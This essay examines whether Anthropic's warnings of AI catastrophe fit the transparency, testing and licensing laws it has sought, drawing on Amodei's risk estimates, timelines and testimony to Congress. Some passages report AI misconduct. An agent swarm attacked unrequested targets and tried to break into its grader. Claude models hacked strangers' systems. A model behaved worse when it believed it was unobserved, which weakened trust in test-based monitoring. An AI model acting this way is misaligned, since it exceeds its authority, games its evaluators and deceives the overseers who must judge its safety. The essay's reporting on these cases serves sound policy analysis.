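# Anthropic's Warnings of AI Catastrophe and the Laws It Has Asked For

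## The charge of inconsistency and the four kinds of rule it concerns

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company, best known for its Claude models and chatbot. The siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, former executives at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded it in 2021 with several colleagues. They had left OpenAI because they doubted its commitment to safety, according to Built In's company profile, *Anthropic*. Dario Amodei is the chief executive, and Jack Clark, another co-founder, has been the company's public voice on policy. Anthropic builds frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time. Its founders reasoned that a leading company that builds carefully can lead its rivals to do the same.

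Anthropic's leaders also say that this technology could cause a catastrophe within a few years, meaning mass death or very large damage, either because people use AI to make biological or cyber weapons or because humans lose control of the systems. Since 2023 they have asked governments for laws to reduce that risk. Critics, many of them in the AI safety community (researchers and campaigners who work to prevent such outcomes), say these laws are too weak for anyone who believes this. Defenders answer that they were the strongest laws that could pass, or the strongest that anyone could write well at the time. Judging between the two sides requires knowing what the laws would do, and when.

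### Four kinds of rule

A transparency mandate makes developers publish their safety plans and test results and report serious incidents. It sets no safety standard that they must meet. The best-known example is California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine American, European and voluntary schemes by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations by developers that earn at least $500 million a year. Developers must publish their plan before a release and report incidents afterward within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

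Under SB 53, a careless developer's liability depends on what it has promised. A company that breaks its own safety framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it (Morrison Foerster, 2025). A company that covers the required topics with lax promises, and keeps them, breaks no rule. The statute, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The maximum fine per violation is therefore a thousandth of the law's financial threshold for a catastrophe.

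Under licensing, a developer may not train or release a model until a public authority, or a body it authorises, has approved it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) lists three points at which approval could be required: before training, before the release of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone who has them can copy and run), and before customers get access to a model that stays on the developer's own computers. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) gives two reasons for licensing development as well as release: thieves can steal a model before its launch, and companies already use new models internally and try them out on outside testers.

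*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a gradual path to licensing training runs. Companies would first notify the government of a planned run. Later they would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those regulators require for nuclear power plants. Eventually they might need approval in advance, and a run would not go ahead unless the regulator was satisfied that the risk was low enough. Licensing puts the burden of proof on the company and stops a careless developer before it does damage, so long as the regulator can recognise carelessness.

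Licensing has had respectable backers for some time. *Certified Safe* (2024) records that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jason Matheny, then head of the research organisation RAND, spoke in favour of it before the US Senate, and that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included it in a bipartisan plan. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three frontier AI bills in early December, including Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before any advanced model is released.

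Blocking power, which is closely related to licensing, is the legal authority to stop or reverse the release of a model found too dangerous. It can exist without any requirement of prior approval. In that case, the developer can release the model unless the government acts, and the government has to show why it should be blocked. A careless developer is stopped only if someone has tested its model and an official is willing to use the power.

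Under liability law, someone injured by an AI system can sue, and a court decides whether the developer must pay. The prospect of paying is supposed to make developers careful beforehand. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) argues that liability should be the main instrument of AI policy because developers create risks that other people bear. Liability makes developers pay for the harm, and it spares regulators from having to write safety rules for a technology that the companies understand better.

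Nobody could collect damages for a catastrophe, because they would bankrupt the developer or the courts might no longer be working. Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophes that nearly happened. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial recruits 100 people by deception, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. Ordinary damages come to $10 million. If the court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, an expected cost of $2 billion, each plaintiff would collect another $20 million in punitive damages. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, so judges or legislators would first have to change the doctrine. The scheme also does nothing about dangers that give no warning, as Weil (2024) concedes in *The limits of liability*.

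Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, named four factors that should decide between lawsuits after an accident and safety rules before it: who knows more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay in full, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. Developers of frontier AI know more about the risk than officials do, which favours liability, but none could pay for mass death, which favours rules in advance. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues for using both. A law can also let a public authority penalise unsafe practice before anyone is harmed, and this pre-harm enforcement was one of the disputed points in a 2024 California bill.

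A pause stops one company, one country or every developer from training more capable models. It applies before training begins, to careful and careless developers alike. Weil distrusts detailed regulation, but writes that no rules short of a global ban on models beyond some level of capability could ensure safety, because nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe. Amodei has proposed a milder measure he calls pacing, in which training continues but capabilities grow slowly enough for safety work to keep up. The draft SAFE AI Act, the strongest of the three bills that Hashim and his co-authors compared, would let a federal agency limit how fast a company's models improve, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

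### The charge as an argument

Shakeel Hashim, who edits the AI policy newsletter *Transformer*, made the charge in October 2026, after the press published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The draft gave the responsible department no way to ever set safety standards for models. Clark had recently said that full recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems build their successors without human help, might arrive the following year. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the omission "indefensible" given the company's own view of how fast AI is advancing.

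Stated generally, the argument has five steps:

1. Anthropic's leaders believe that a catastrophe from AI is a substantial possibility.
2. They believe that it may come soon.
3. The rules they ask for would lower the risk only a little.
4. Stronger rules would lower it more, and could be had.
5. Someone who believes all of this, and wants to avoid a catastrophe, would ask for the stronger rules.

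The critic concludes that if the leaders did not ask for stronger rules, then either they do not believe their own warnings or they want something else more than they want to avoid disaster. This argument requires the leaders to *believe* that their requests are weak and that better laws are achievable. A critic who shows only that both things are true has shown that the leaders made a mistake, which is a lesser charge.

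Amodei has largely conceded that Anthropic's requests were weak. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote of the transparency laws, chip export controls and data collection that Anthropic had supported until then: "These are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible." CSIS compared nine frameworks, ranked the one Anthropic had proposed to legislators among the lightest, and noted that it lacked the security requirements found in all the others. In September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups told the Senate, in a letter published by ARI (2026), that the companies' voluntary disclosures would keep falling short without binding federal standards. In Anthropic's defence, Amodei intended transparency partly as a step towards stricter laws, for which published tests and incident reports would supply the evidence. The benefit of a transparency law therefore depends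 on whether the stricter laws arrive in time, so this defence is weaker if the leaders' timeline is short.

Most of the replies dispute the claim that stronger rules were available. Amodei argues that in 2023 and 2024 too little was known about the form the risks would take, so a strict law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Politics is another obstacle, and CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed while more moderate ones became law. Amodei also calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because rivals, above all in authoritarian countries, would not slow down.

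The second reply is less independent of Anthropic than it looks. CSIS reports that compulsory outside evaluation was dropped from both the California and New York laws amid industry opposition. Whether a strong bill can pass therefore depends partly on what the large developers, including Anthropic, say about it.

A different reply concerns the belief in catastrophe itself. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it, and rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. On that view, a frightening estimate is no reason to stop, because careful work can bring it down. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a persistent critic, objects at the outset of *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Even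 if Amodei is right, the reply addresses only the demand for a pause. If the risk depends on how developers build, rules that bind careless developers become more important.

### Three things called inconsistency

The argument above is that Anthropic's leaders ask for laws that do not match what they say about the danger. Quartz noted this contrast in its report on an essay that Amodei published in January 2026. Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be one or two years away, and his remedies, which Quartz called "unglamorous", included transparency laws. To establish this kind of inconsistency, a critic must compare statements and requests from the same months and rule out innocent explanations, such as a sincere belief that nothing stronger would pass.

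Critics also allege a gap between what Anthropic requests in public and what it seeks in private. Their main evidence is the draft bill of October 2026. In June, Amodei had publicly called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Under the draft, as Hashim describes it, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or to the independent evaluators. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said afterwards that the draft's language on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. The leaders' estimates of catastrophe hardly matter to this charge, since someone who thought the danger trivial could still find the two policy documents inconsistent.

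The remaining complaint is about Anthropic's conduct. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei warns of a reckless race while his company is winning it and preparing to go public. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI risk, *What could be more topical on the EAF* argues that Anthropic once committed to sounding the alarm if the evidence turned bad, but never specified how it would decide to stop. When Anthropic amended its responsible scaling policy, its published rules on which safeguards must accompany more capable models, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said that it was dropping a "veneer of safety".

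This last charge is harder to prove than it sounds, because a company can consistently ask for a limit on every developer and decline to adopt it alone if doing so would only let less careful rivals take the lead. Some of Anthropic's conduct has also gone further than the law required. In April 2026 it withheld Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help, from general release and gave it only to vetted organisations. CSIS notes that no authority could have compelled that decision. A critic can fairly reply that another company might have released the model, and that the laws Anthropic had supported up to then would not have stopped it.

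The company's requests have also changed over time. In 2025 it backed transparency laws. In June 2026 it asked for mandatory outside testing and power to block releases, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that it would face the opposite accusation, of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. By September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, was asking governments to help slow the whole industry, and in November he added legal speed limits on AI systems that build their successors. The October draft is an exception to this progression. Someone could therefore find the charge convincing for 2025 but not for November 2026, or the reverse if the leaders' fears have grown faster than their demands.

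## What Anthropic's leaders have said about the size and timing of the danger

The charge against Anthropic depends on what its leaders believe about the danger. The best-known evidence of their beliefs is the probability of disaster that Dario Amodei has given in public at least three times, in different words each time.

At a Fortune conference in Utah in July 2023, a journalist asked Amodei whether he was ultimately an optimist or a pessimist about AI. He guessed that things would go "really well" but saw "a risk, maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong", as Oreskovic reported in *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* (2023). He also sorted the dangers by how far off they were. He said bias and misinformation were already here, and that within a couple of years, models that were good at science and biology would let people do "very bad things". Later, systems that act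 on their own might become hard to stop and, at the extreme, pose an existential risk, meaning human extinction or something nearly as final. He told the audience not to "freak out" about existential risk yet.

By October 2023, Amodei had put the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%. Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* (2023), a technology podcast episode, quoted the remark. Amodei had probably made it in a long interview for The Logan Bartlett Show's *EP 82* (2023), which has a chapter titled "Probability of AI Catastrophe".

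Amodei gave his well-known estimate of 25% on a stage in Washington on September 17, 2025. Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of the news site Axios, asked him for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) defined the term more narrowly, as the chance that AI destroys humanity. Amodei said "I really hate that term", then put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25% and the chance that they go "really, really well" at 75%.

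The 25% figure was already the top of Amodei's earlier range, so these figures do not show that he grew more worried between 2023 and 2025. But in January 2026 he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023. That 20,000-word essay (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay*) is his fullest account of the risks.

On Lenny's Podcast in July 2025, Benjamin Mann, another co-founder, put his own estimate between zero and 10%. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, an alignment lead at Anthropic (alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. He added that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, under control. Some people saw this as fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock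 market listing, but Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) noted that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the risk at 10% to 20%.

### What the 25% covers

VandeHei asked about the destruction of humanity, but Amodei answered about things going badly. Some of the press ignored the difference. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* treated the figure as the chance of what the reporter called a "society-ending disaster". Amodei's two figures add up to 100%, so they leave no room for a future that is mediocre or bad in an ordinary way. He was roughly dividing the future into two outcomes, and extinction falls within the worse one, so his estimate of the chance of extinction is at most 25% and could be far lower.

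The 10% to 25% estimate almost certainly includes misuse. CryptoRank's *AI CEO Warns of a 25% Chance of Catastrophe*, a summary of the 2023 interview, attributes the figure both to AI systems malfunctioning and to people, organisations or states misusing them. CryptoRank is a weak source, but Amodei's January 2026 essay also covers both. It lists five kinds of risk: AI systems that turn against people, terrorists who use AI to kill on a large scale, governments or companies that use it to seize power, economic disruption, and indirect effects of rapid change. Amodei worries more about seizures of power than about terrorists, and describes a possible "global totalitarian dictatorship". Most people might survive such a future, but nobody would say that it had gone really, really well.

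Amodei probably does not count economic disruption by itself as things going really badly. He has forecast that AI will disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, yet he put the chance of a very good outcome at 75%.

Amodei gave no period for his 25% estimate. Hubinger's estimate has one, and so does a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research project, which asked AI researchers for the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment within 100 years. Their median answer was 5% and their mean 14.4%. A 25% chance over a century and a 25% chance over five years call for very different laws, and Amodei's words could mean either. In the January essay, he comes closest to dating a catastrophe in a passage on biological weapons. Few people today have both the skill to make such a weapon and the wish to use it, but a sufficiently capable model could give the skill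 to people who already have the wish by leading them through the process over weeks or months. At an event in early 2025, he had estimated that this would raise the number of people capable of such destruction from the tens of thousands to the tens of millions. He would bet against an attack happening immediately once this becomes possible, but over "a few years of time" he sees a serious risk of a major one, with casualties possibly in the millions.

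The number also comes without a stated assumption about policy, which matters most for judging Anthropic's requests. One person might mean that the chance of disaster is 10% if governments act well and 40% if they do not, and that the two are equally likely. The overall chance is then 25%, and good policy lowers the chance by 30 percentage points compared with bad policy. Another might mean that the chance is 25% under today's laws and that better laws would reduce it to 24%. Only the first would have a strong reason to campaign for tough laws. In January 2026 Amodei did state a condition, writing that the odds are good "if we act decisively and carefully", but he no longer gave a number.

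In the November 2026 essay where he objects to treating the risk as a throw of dice, Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and says that he came to this view before Anthropic existed. If so, he already held it when he gave his estimates of 10% to 25% and of 25%, so the objection cannot be a change of mind about them, and it is reasonably consistent with them. A doctor can tell a smoker that he has a 25% chance of lung disease and that quitting will lower it, because the 25% includes a guess about whether he will quit.

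On this reading, the objection explains the 25% figure and makes it more useful to the critics. If careful choices would bring the risk close to zero, then almost all of the 25% comes from careless choices that Amodei expects somebody to make. To withdraw the figure, he would have to argue that good choices have become nearly certain, and he does not think so. In the same essay, he calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and the present "this most treacherous stretch of the journey". He has not given a current estimate of the risk based on the choices that companies and governments are now likely to make.

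### The dates

Amodei has been more precise about timing than about harm, but most of his timing forecasts are for the arrival of what he calls "powerful AI". He defines this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do at a computer, and can work alone on tasks for days or weeks. Millions of copies could run at once, at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

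He first gave a date for it in *Machines of Loving Grace*, his optimistic essay of October 2024. He returned to the subject in early 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and again in his essays of January and June 2026. The Council published the transcript of the 2025 event as *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*.

| Date | His words | Implied arrival of powerful AI |
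|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | "as early as 2026" | 2026 at the earliest |
| Early 2025 | "two years, three years, maybe four years" | 2027 to 2029 |
| January 2026 | "as little as 1–2 years away" | 2027 or early 2028 at the earliest |
| June 2026 | "only a year or two longer" of scaling | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 |

Amodei's June forecast was about the arrival of powerful AI, not the date of a catastrophe. He called that arrival likely only if the scaling laws, the regular improvement of models as developers add computing power, continue to hold. He wrote separately that biological risks "may soon follow" the cyber risks of that spring, and that serious risks from AI acting on its own "may not be far behind". At the Council he had put his confidence at "maybe 70 or 80 percent". In January he saw "a decent chance" of powerful AI within one to two years and "a very strong chance" within the next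 few, and he noted that many of its effects on society might take a few years longer.

The dates implied by Amodei's forecasts have hardly moved in two years, whereas forecasts of this kind often stay five years away however much time passes. His shorter-term forecasts are a partial check on his judgement. In early 2025 he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In January 2026 some of the strongest engineers he knew were handing over almost all their coding to AI, and by June AI was writing "most of the code at major AI companies". For the industry as a whole, the forecast was too early, perhaps by months. He had also said that Anthropic's models might reach the company's threshold for biological weapons risk in 2025. In the middle of that year, the company decided that it could release Claude Opus 4 only with the stricter protections it had prepared for that threshold.

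Recursive self-improvement would shorten these dates further. In January Amodei thought that a generation of AI able to build the next one by itself "may be only 1–2 years away". Jack Clark had been more cautious in October 2025, when he wrote in the essay *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* that self-improving AI had not yet arrived, though AI was already improving parts of its successors with growing independence. A year later he thought fully self-improving AI might arrive in 2027. By then Amodei was writing that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation.

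Amodei's most specific warning comes from the same September 2026 essay. It followed what he calls the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents (many copies of an AI system working together) attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that was grading them. The damage was minimal. But Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months (between March and September 2027), a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over "the entire internet" through a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, more than a hundred times the $1 billion that counts as catastrophic under California's SB 53.

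Unlike the 25% figure, this warning includes a mechanism, a period and a cost. He was describing what such a swarm could do if capabilities rise and the misbehaviour stays as bad, and he gave no probability for it.

### A low risk today and a high risk overall

Anthropic's official risk report sounds far calmer. It concluded that as of July 2026 the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment of its models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, was low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published a review of that part of the report on October 20, 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers the review under the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low".

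METR agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk, and after seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, it thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

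Amodei's January essay contains evidence that supports the doubt about detection. He reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could sometimes recognise that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers altered a model's internal workings to make it believe it was not being evaluated, it behaved worse. Tests can therefore miss bad behaviour that appears only when a model believes it is not being tested.

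The effect on the evidence can be large. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that the true risk is high, and the company's tests would give a reassuring result 90% of the time if the risk were low and 60% of the time if it were high. A reassuring result should then lower the outsider's estimate only to about 7%.

There is also some reason not to rely on Anthropic's own explanations of its models' behavior. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company whose list of complaints Mowshowitz reproduces, noted that Anthropic had written to Congress about incidents in which Claude hacked strangers' systems. In the letter, Anthropic attributed the incidents to a "misconfiguration" rather than misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back, and Amodei has conceded that the company could have handled the matter better.

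Still, the low estimate is consistent with the 25%. The risk report covers one company's models, as they existed in July 2026, and one kind of danger. Amodei's figure covers every developer, misuse as well as misalignment, and an unstated period into the future. To use invented figures, if the chance of a catastrophe were 0.1% this year, 1% next year, and 4%, 8% and 14% in the three years after that, the risk today would be low by most people's standards, but the risk over the five years would be about 25%.

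METR's reason for agreeing makes such a pattern more plausible. If limited capability keeps the risk low, that protection weakens as the models improve, and Amodei expects powerful AI within a year or two. Someone who accepts both his dates and METR's review has little reason to be reassured by the low rating, unless safeguards improve about as fast as the models do.

### What a small reduction in risk is worth

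The 25% estimate and the dates are not enough to determine which laws a worried person should support, because laws have costs and may fail. To see how much a law needs to achieve, suppose a rule lowers the chance of an event that would kill 10 million people by one percentage point, say from 3% to 2%. It would save 100,000 lives in expectation. That is worth $1 trillion at $10 million a life, roughly the value American agencies use when they weigh safety rules.

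If the rule costs $10 billion, it breaks even with a 1% chance of working, since 1% of $1 trillion is $10 billion. With a 10% chance, its expected benefit is ten times its cost.

Someone who thinks the danger is remote will not accept the starting point. If the chance of the event is only 1 in 10,000, a rule certain to prevent it would save 1,000 expected lives, worth $10 billion, and would just pay for itself. Amodei wrote in January that regulation imposes costs on companies that doubt the risk, and that "there is some chance they are right!" His worry about coercing people who disagree is reasonable, but it is less help to him in deciding what to ask for on his own estimates, since he puts the chance of things going really badly at 25%.

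The result does not hold for a rule that does nothing. If a rule's chance of working is below 1%, it is a waste of money however terrible the event. Amodei's fear that early laws will miss the real dangers is partly a fear of such rules. As evidence he cites Anthropic's own voluntary rules, under which requirements that mattered little could end up consuming "95% of our compliance efforts". Waste on that scale raises a rule's cost more than it lowers its chance of working. A rule that costs $200 billion because only a twentieth of the effort is useful needs a 20% chance of working to be worth the money. That is a substantial requirement, but it is far from proof that the rule is not worth having.

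A rule that raises the risk does more damage to the argument. It might do so by holding back careful developers while careless ones catch up, or by provoking a backlash that blocks better laws later. Let *p* be the chance that the rule cuts the risk by one point and *q* the chance that it raises the risk by one point:

Expected net benefit = (*p* − *q*) × $1 trillion − $10 billion

With *p* at 10% and *q* at zero, the rule is worth $90 billion. With *p* at 10% and *q* at 12%, it causes 2,000 expected deaths, valued at $20 billion, and adds $10 billion in compliance costs. The rule only needs to be one percentage point more likely to help than to harm, so the cost to industry rarely decides whether it is worthwhile. For someone who believes the risk is substantial, expense is therefore a weak reason to oppose a rule of this size. The belief that it would backfire may be a good reason, but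 it needs evidence for *q*.

For extinction, this calculation gives absurd answers. One percentage point of risk for eight billion people equals 80 million expected deaths, or $800 trillion at the same price per life, about seven years of world output. No society could pay that, so economists have to ask instead how much of their income people would give up.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles I. Jones compares the risk from AI with the Covid pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output to reduce a risk of death of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. At the usual value of $10 million per life, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of dying, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year. Jones finds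 that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified, even if it might remove only part of the risk and the welfare of future generations is given no weight.

For the United States that is about $300 billion a year, thirty times the one-off cost of the rule in the example. Jones's result is a strong argument against anyone who accepts that the risk is even 1% but thinks ordinary compliance costs are too high. The weakest part of the calculation is the effectiveness of the spending, since nobody has measured how much risk a billion dollars of safety research or enforcement removes. His model also assumes that money can be wasted but cannot make the danger worse, so the result does not address Amodei's objection that a badly written law might.

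## The early requests to Congress for mandatory testing, 2023 and 2024

Amodei showed little of his fear of badly written laws when he spoke to Congress in 2023. On July 25, he testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee, alongside the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, wanted to move from general principles to enforceable laws. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, wondered aloud whether the Senate would do anything.

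In his *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), Amodei most wanted to alert the senators to the misuse of biology. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts, studying whether AI could supply the steps in making a biological weapon that can't be learned from Google or a textbook. The models of the day could supply some of them, but incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from their progress, Amodei saw a "substantial risk" that models would supply all the missing steps within two to three years, or between July 2025 and July 2026, enabling many more people to carry out a large attack.

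He asked for three things:

- **A secure supply chain.** The United States should keep advanced chips, the machines that make them and trained models away from bad actors. Frontier developers, including Anthropic, should have to meet strict cybersecurity standards.
- **A testing and auditing regime for new and more powerful models.** Amodei compared them to cars and airplanes, which are useful but can kill people if their makers design them badly.
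- **Money for the science of measurement.** Most of the work would fall to NIST, the federal agency that sets technical standards.

### Testing as a condition of release

Amodei wrote that new AI models "should have to pass a rigorous battery of safety tests" during development and again before release to the public or customers. Seven companies had promised the White House a few days earlier that they would test their models. Amodei suggested that legislation could go further by making tests compulsory for all models and requiring each model to meet set standards before deployment. Because AI systems are hard to control even when developers try, he saw a real possibility that the standards would cause a "substantial slowdown" in AI development, and he thought this might be necessary.

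Amodei's spoken answers in the official hearing record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), were at least as strong. Under his proposal, outside testers and government national security experts would carry out some of the tests. He described the arrangement as "basically prior restraint", a legal term for censorship before publication. Because a dangerous model would sometimes pass the tests, he also wanted a way to recall or modify models after release.

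This comes close to licensing, though Amodei did not use the word and left open who would decide whether a model had passed. Blumenthal had suggested a licensing regime in his opening remarks, Bengio asked for licences, and Russell supported both licensing and a national agency. Amodei was "agnostic" about whether the job should go to a new agency or an existing one, so long as it happened fast. He said he would "really target 2025, 2026" for putting restraints in place. He told Hawley that without them, "we're going to have a really bad time".

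Bengio gave the hearing's only estimate of what such rules might achieve. He thought the right regulation could make a rogue AI perhaps 100 times less likely to appear. He did not explain to the senators how he calculated this, and the figure is probably best read as a strong opinion. But none of the three witnesses told the subcommittee that it was too early for binding rules.

Amodei told Congress that the tests were not ready. He called the science of testing AI systems "in its infancy", since developers could not easily find all of a model's bad behaviour without first releasing the model widely. He warned that a regulator that could not measure the risks would be a "rubber stamp", and that the government would be "shooting in the dark" until somebody worked out how to measure them.

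Anthropic had given reasons for this view the month before, in a submission to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department. Its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023) reported that seven PhD students and a professor had needed six months to build a single test of social bias. The Alignment Research Center, an outside nonprofit, was checking whether one of Anthropic's models could copy itself and acquire resources, but such auditors still relied heavily on the developers' staff.

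Anthropic's solution was to phase in the requirements. Developers would first disclose their test methods and results, at least to regulators, and the government would set standards later. Red teaming, in which outside experts try to make a model misbehave, would be required before release once there were enough good red teams. Developers would also register large training runs with the government before starting them. Anthropic suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations, which California's SB 53 now uses. If a model crossed a risk threshold and its safeguards were inadequate, the developer would have to halt deployment.

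### The requests of 2024

Eight months after the hearing, Anthropic no longer expected mandatory testing soon. Its *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) predicted that some form of outside testing would "ultimately" be a legal requirement for releasing AI models widely, but said it was "not obvious" what standards would work at the time and that finding out would take experiments over the coming years.

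Anthropic described how the testing might work. Companies would first run fast, automated tests, designed to raise false alarms rather than miss a danger. Any model that set off an alarm would then undergo slower testing, probably by human experts. After a period of practice runs, the law would require a small set of tests in areas where companies had weak incentives to police themselves and the gain in safety justified the burden. Anthropic acknowledged that its own responsible scaling policy could not serve this purpose, because a single private company made all the decisions under it.

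It said it was going slowly because regulations are hard to remove once passed, and that it would therefore argue for the "minimal viable policy". That approach is sensible for most laws but fits less well with a grave threat expected in 2025 or 2026. The paper does not mention the deadline that Amodei had urged on Hawley.

In *The case for targeted regulation*, published on October 31, 2024, Anthropic again set a deadline, writing that governments should urgently act within eighteen months. It had good reason for alarm. In October 2023 its best model could solve about 2% of a test of real software engineering problems, and a year later a newer one solved 49%. On the hardest part of a graduate-level science test, the best score had risen in ten months from 38.8% to 77.3%, close to the 81.2% that human experts scored. Models did not yet help a would-be weapon maker much more than existing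 software and the internet did, but the additional help they gave was growing rapidly.

Anthropic's warnings had become more urgent, but its demands had not grown. It asked for a simple, narrow law that would require developers to publish their safety policies and risk evaluations, provide some way to check that they were telling the truth, and give them reasons to make those policies good. It did not ask for outside testing as a condition of release, which had been the centre of the 2023 testimony. In 2023 Amodei had also been ready for a substantial slowdown, whereas the company now wanted a large reduction in risk for a "small and manageable" compliance burden.

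Still, Anthropic was asking for more than transparency. It pointed out that under disclosure rules alone, companies "could simply declare very weak safety and security practices". Critics later found the same gap in SB 53. To close it, Anthropic suggested, regulators could name the dangers every policy had to cover or set the standards a policy had to meet. The company was uncertain which mechanism was best and said it was "not wedded" to any approach, but it wanted one that "a critical mass of stakeholders" could support.

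### The end of the eighteen months

The eighteen months that began on October 31, 2024, ended on April 30, 2026, within the period for which Amodei had forecast the biological danger.

Congress had passed no safety law for frontier models by the deadline. According to National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026), federal policy consisted of an executive order from December 2025, aimed largely at state AI laws, and a nonbinding draft framework that the White House had released in March. In mid-April Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress' Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026) gave "long odds" to a federal standard passing that year. Days before the deadline, The Next Web (2026) reported on a discussion draft, not yet formally introduced, that would let federal and state officials and private parties sue AI developers. In 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1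 to strip a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, which kept the states free to legislate but added no federal protection.

One bill in Congress resembled Amodei's 2023 request. In autumn 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal, the two senators who had questioned him, introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act. According to Fortune's opinion article *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026), it would require developers to submit their most advanced models for testing and risk assessment before deployment. The bill did not pass. In mid-September 2026, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) still reported that consensus was elusive and that President Trump opposed regulation.

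In 2024, Anthropic preferred a federal law but feared that Congress would be too slow, and it named state regulation as the backstop. One such state law, California's SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) called the law's rules the nation's first safety and transparency requirements for catastrophic risks from frontier AI. They met Anthropic's request for published policies but not its request for pressure to make those policies good.

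Amodei has a fair point that politicians were hard to persuade before they had seen the danger. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) traces a shift in Washington to the announcement of Mythos in April 2026, the month in which Anthropic's window for government action closed.

### The change of mind about standards

By July 2025 Anthropic opposed the kind of rule it had once requested. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed disclosure requirements and argued that rigid government-imposed standards would be "especially counterproductive" because evaluation methods go out of date within months.

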